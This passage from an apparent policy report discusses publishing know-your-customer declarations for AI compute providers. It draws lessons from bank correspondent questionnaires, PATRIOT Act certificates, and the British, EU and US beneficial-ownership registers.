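Buying a large amount of compute also differs from buying a shell company. Someone could order a shell company by email for perhaps a few thousand dollars, while 758 H100s would cost about $8.2 million for 90 days at the price used earlier, and the customer would normally have to negotiate. A neocloud that takes the wrong customer may lose access to chips, so it has a stronger incentive to check than most company formation firms had. The share of lenient firms among large neoclouds could therefore be much lower than 48 percent.

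Resellers that rent a few servers to anyone with a payment card are more similar. Their sales are small, many customers never speak to anyone, and a buyer who is refused can try another website. If Chinese companies wanted to split up a large order, they would probably start with these resellers.

Governments or chip suppliers could run the same experiment on compute providers. They would send comparable applications to providers with and without public declarations and record which providers asked about ownership. Some of the applications would conceal a parent company in Shenzhen. This would be the most direct test of whether a declaration predicts how a provider behaves. Private researchers would need legal advice first, because they would be giving providers false information.

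### Banks that publish their answers

Banks have come closest to routinely publishing KYC declarations. A bank that wants to make payments in dollars usually needs an account at an American bank, known as a correspondent bank. Before opening the account, the American bank asks how the other bank checks its customers, because it will be handling payments for people it has never met. A chip supplier is in much the same position when it sells to a neocloud.

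The Wolfsberg Group, an association of about a dozen large international banks, wrote a standard questionnaire for this purpose. It has more than 100 questions, mostly answered yes or no, on subjects such as ownership, customer identification, sanctions screening, staff training and audits. Many banks put their completed forms on their websites so they don't have to fill in a new one for every partner. On the form, a bank states whether more than 10 percent of its customers or revenue come from non-residents and, if so, lists the top five countries. This is a rough version of the country breakdown in the Skarvik declaration.

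Banks also publish a shorter certificate under the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. In it, a foreign bank certifies that it does not provide services to shell banks (banks with no physical presence anywhere) and names someone in the United States who can receive legal documents on its behalf. The foreign bank must renew the certificate every three years. An American bank that obtains the certificate gets some legal protection, so it has a strong reason to insist on one.

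These practices show that publishing a standard account of customer checks does not ruin a company's business. They also suggest how compute providers might start publishing theirs. If the main chip suppliers agreed on one questionnaire, neoclouds would have to complete it anyway, and posting their answers online would cost almost nothing. The suppliers would have to keep customers' names and exact usage in a separate, confidential part.

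The questionnaires are weak evidence that publication improves the checks. A bank can answer "yes" when asked whether it verifies beneficial owners without disclosing how often it fails to do so. Critics call this box-ticking, because the form is mostly about procedures and a company can complete it carefully while running those procedures badly. Danske's misleading answers to its American partners show how seriously a company's answers can misrepresent its practice. For compute, questions about results, such as how many applicants a provider refused and how much compute restricted-country companies used, would help more than a longer list of yes-or-no questions.

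Banks also have supervisors who can visit them, read their files and penalize them for bad checks. Most compute providers have no such supervisor, so a published answer from a neocloud deserves less trust than the same answer from a bank unless an independent auditor has examined it.

### Public registers of owners

#### Britain

Since 2016, British companies have had to report anyone who owns more than 25 percent of their shares or otherwise controls them. Anyone can search the register for free. For years Companies House, the registrar, accepted most of this information without verifying it.

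In 2018, the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 owners on the register whose listed ages were under two, including one not yet born. It also found five people listed as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them. That year the government announced its first conviction for deliberately filing false information on the register. The defendant had registered companies in politicians' names to show how easy it was to do so.

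Publication let outsiders discover these errors but did not get them corrected. Parliament later gave Companies House more power to question and reject filings, which the agency began using in 2024. Since November 2025, company directors and owners have had to start verifying their identities. A compute registry that only collected declarations could also leave errors uncorrected for years.

Global Witness also found some sign of deterrence. Registrations of Scottish limited partnerships, which had featured in several money-laundering cases, fell about 80 percent from their peak after the government required the partnerships to name their owners in 2017. But some of the people behind them may have switched to other kinds of company. Similarly, if only neoclouds in Norway published declarations, a drop in their Chinese business might mean the customers had moved to providers in another country.

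#### The European Union

In 2018 the EU required its member countries to open their registers of beneficial owners to the general public. Two challenges to Luxembourg's register reached the EU Court of Justice, one from a company owner who argued that publication would expose him and his family to fraud, kidnapping and extortion.

The court struck down the requirement on 22 November 2022. It held that open access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and protection of personal data, because anyone could compile information about an owner's wealth and investments and then keep or spread it. The EU had argued that "legitimate interest", the earlier condition for access, was hard to define, but the court did not accept this as a reason to give everyone access. It said that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest. A 2024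 directive makes their access easier, and member countries had until July 2026 to apply that part.

The ruling does not prevent a declaration like Skarvik's, because company totals by country normally contain no personal data. It would be a serious obstacle to publishing the names of a customer's individual owners. A very small customer might also need protection if a total effectively described one person, such as the only Icelandic researcher renting chips.

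The court's distinction would work well for compute. A provider could publish totals and give more detail to those with a specific need for it, such as a supplier deciding whether to ship or a host government investigating diversion. Someone would still have to decide who qualifies, and such decisions have caused delays and disputes over the European registers.

#### The United States

The US Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, which would keep the information confidential. The United States never created a public register of beneficial owners. Egan and Heim, writing before reporting began in January 2024, presented the reporting requirement as FinCEN's response to criminals who hid behind shell companies.

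FinCEN expected reports from about 32 million existing companies. In March 2025, after lawsuits and complaints about the burden on small businesses, it exempted all companies formed in the United States. The exemption removed more than 99 percent of the companies originally covered, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business in the country.

The reports were never public, so this retreat isn't evidence against publication. It does show that even confidential ownership reporting may be politically unacceptable if it covers millions of businesses with little connection to the problem. A KYC declaration for compute would cover far fewer companies, and most of the information would come from checks their chip suppliers already expect.

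The retreat also makes those checks harder. Compute providers never had general access to FinCEN's records, but government investigators could have used them to verify what an American shell company told its provider. For companies formed in the United States, investigators now have to rely more on bank records, court orders and information the provider collected.
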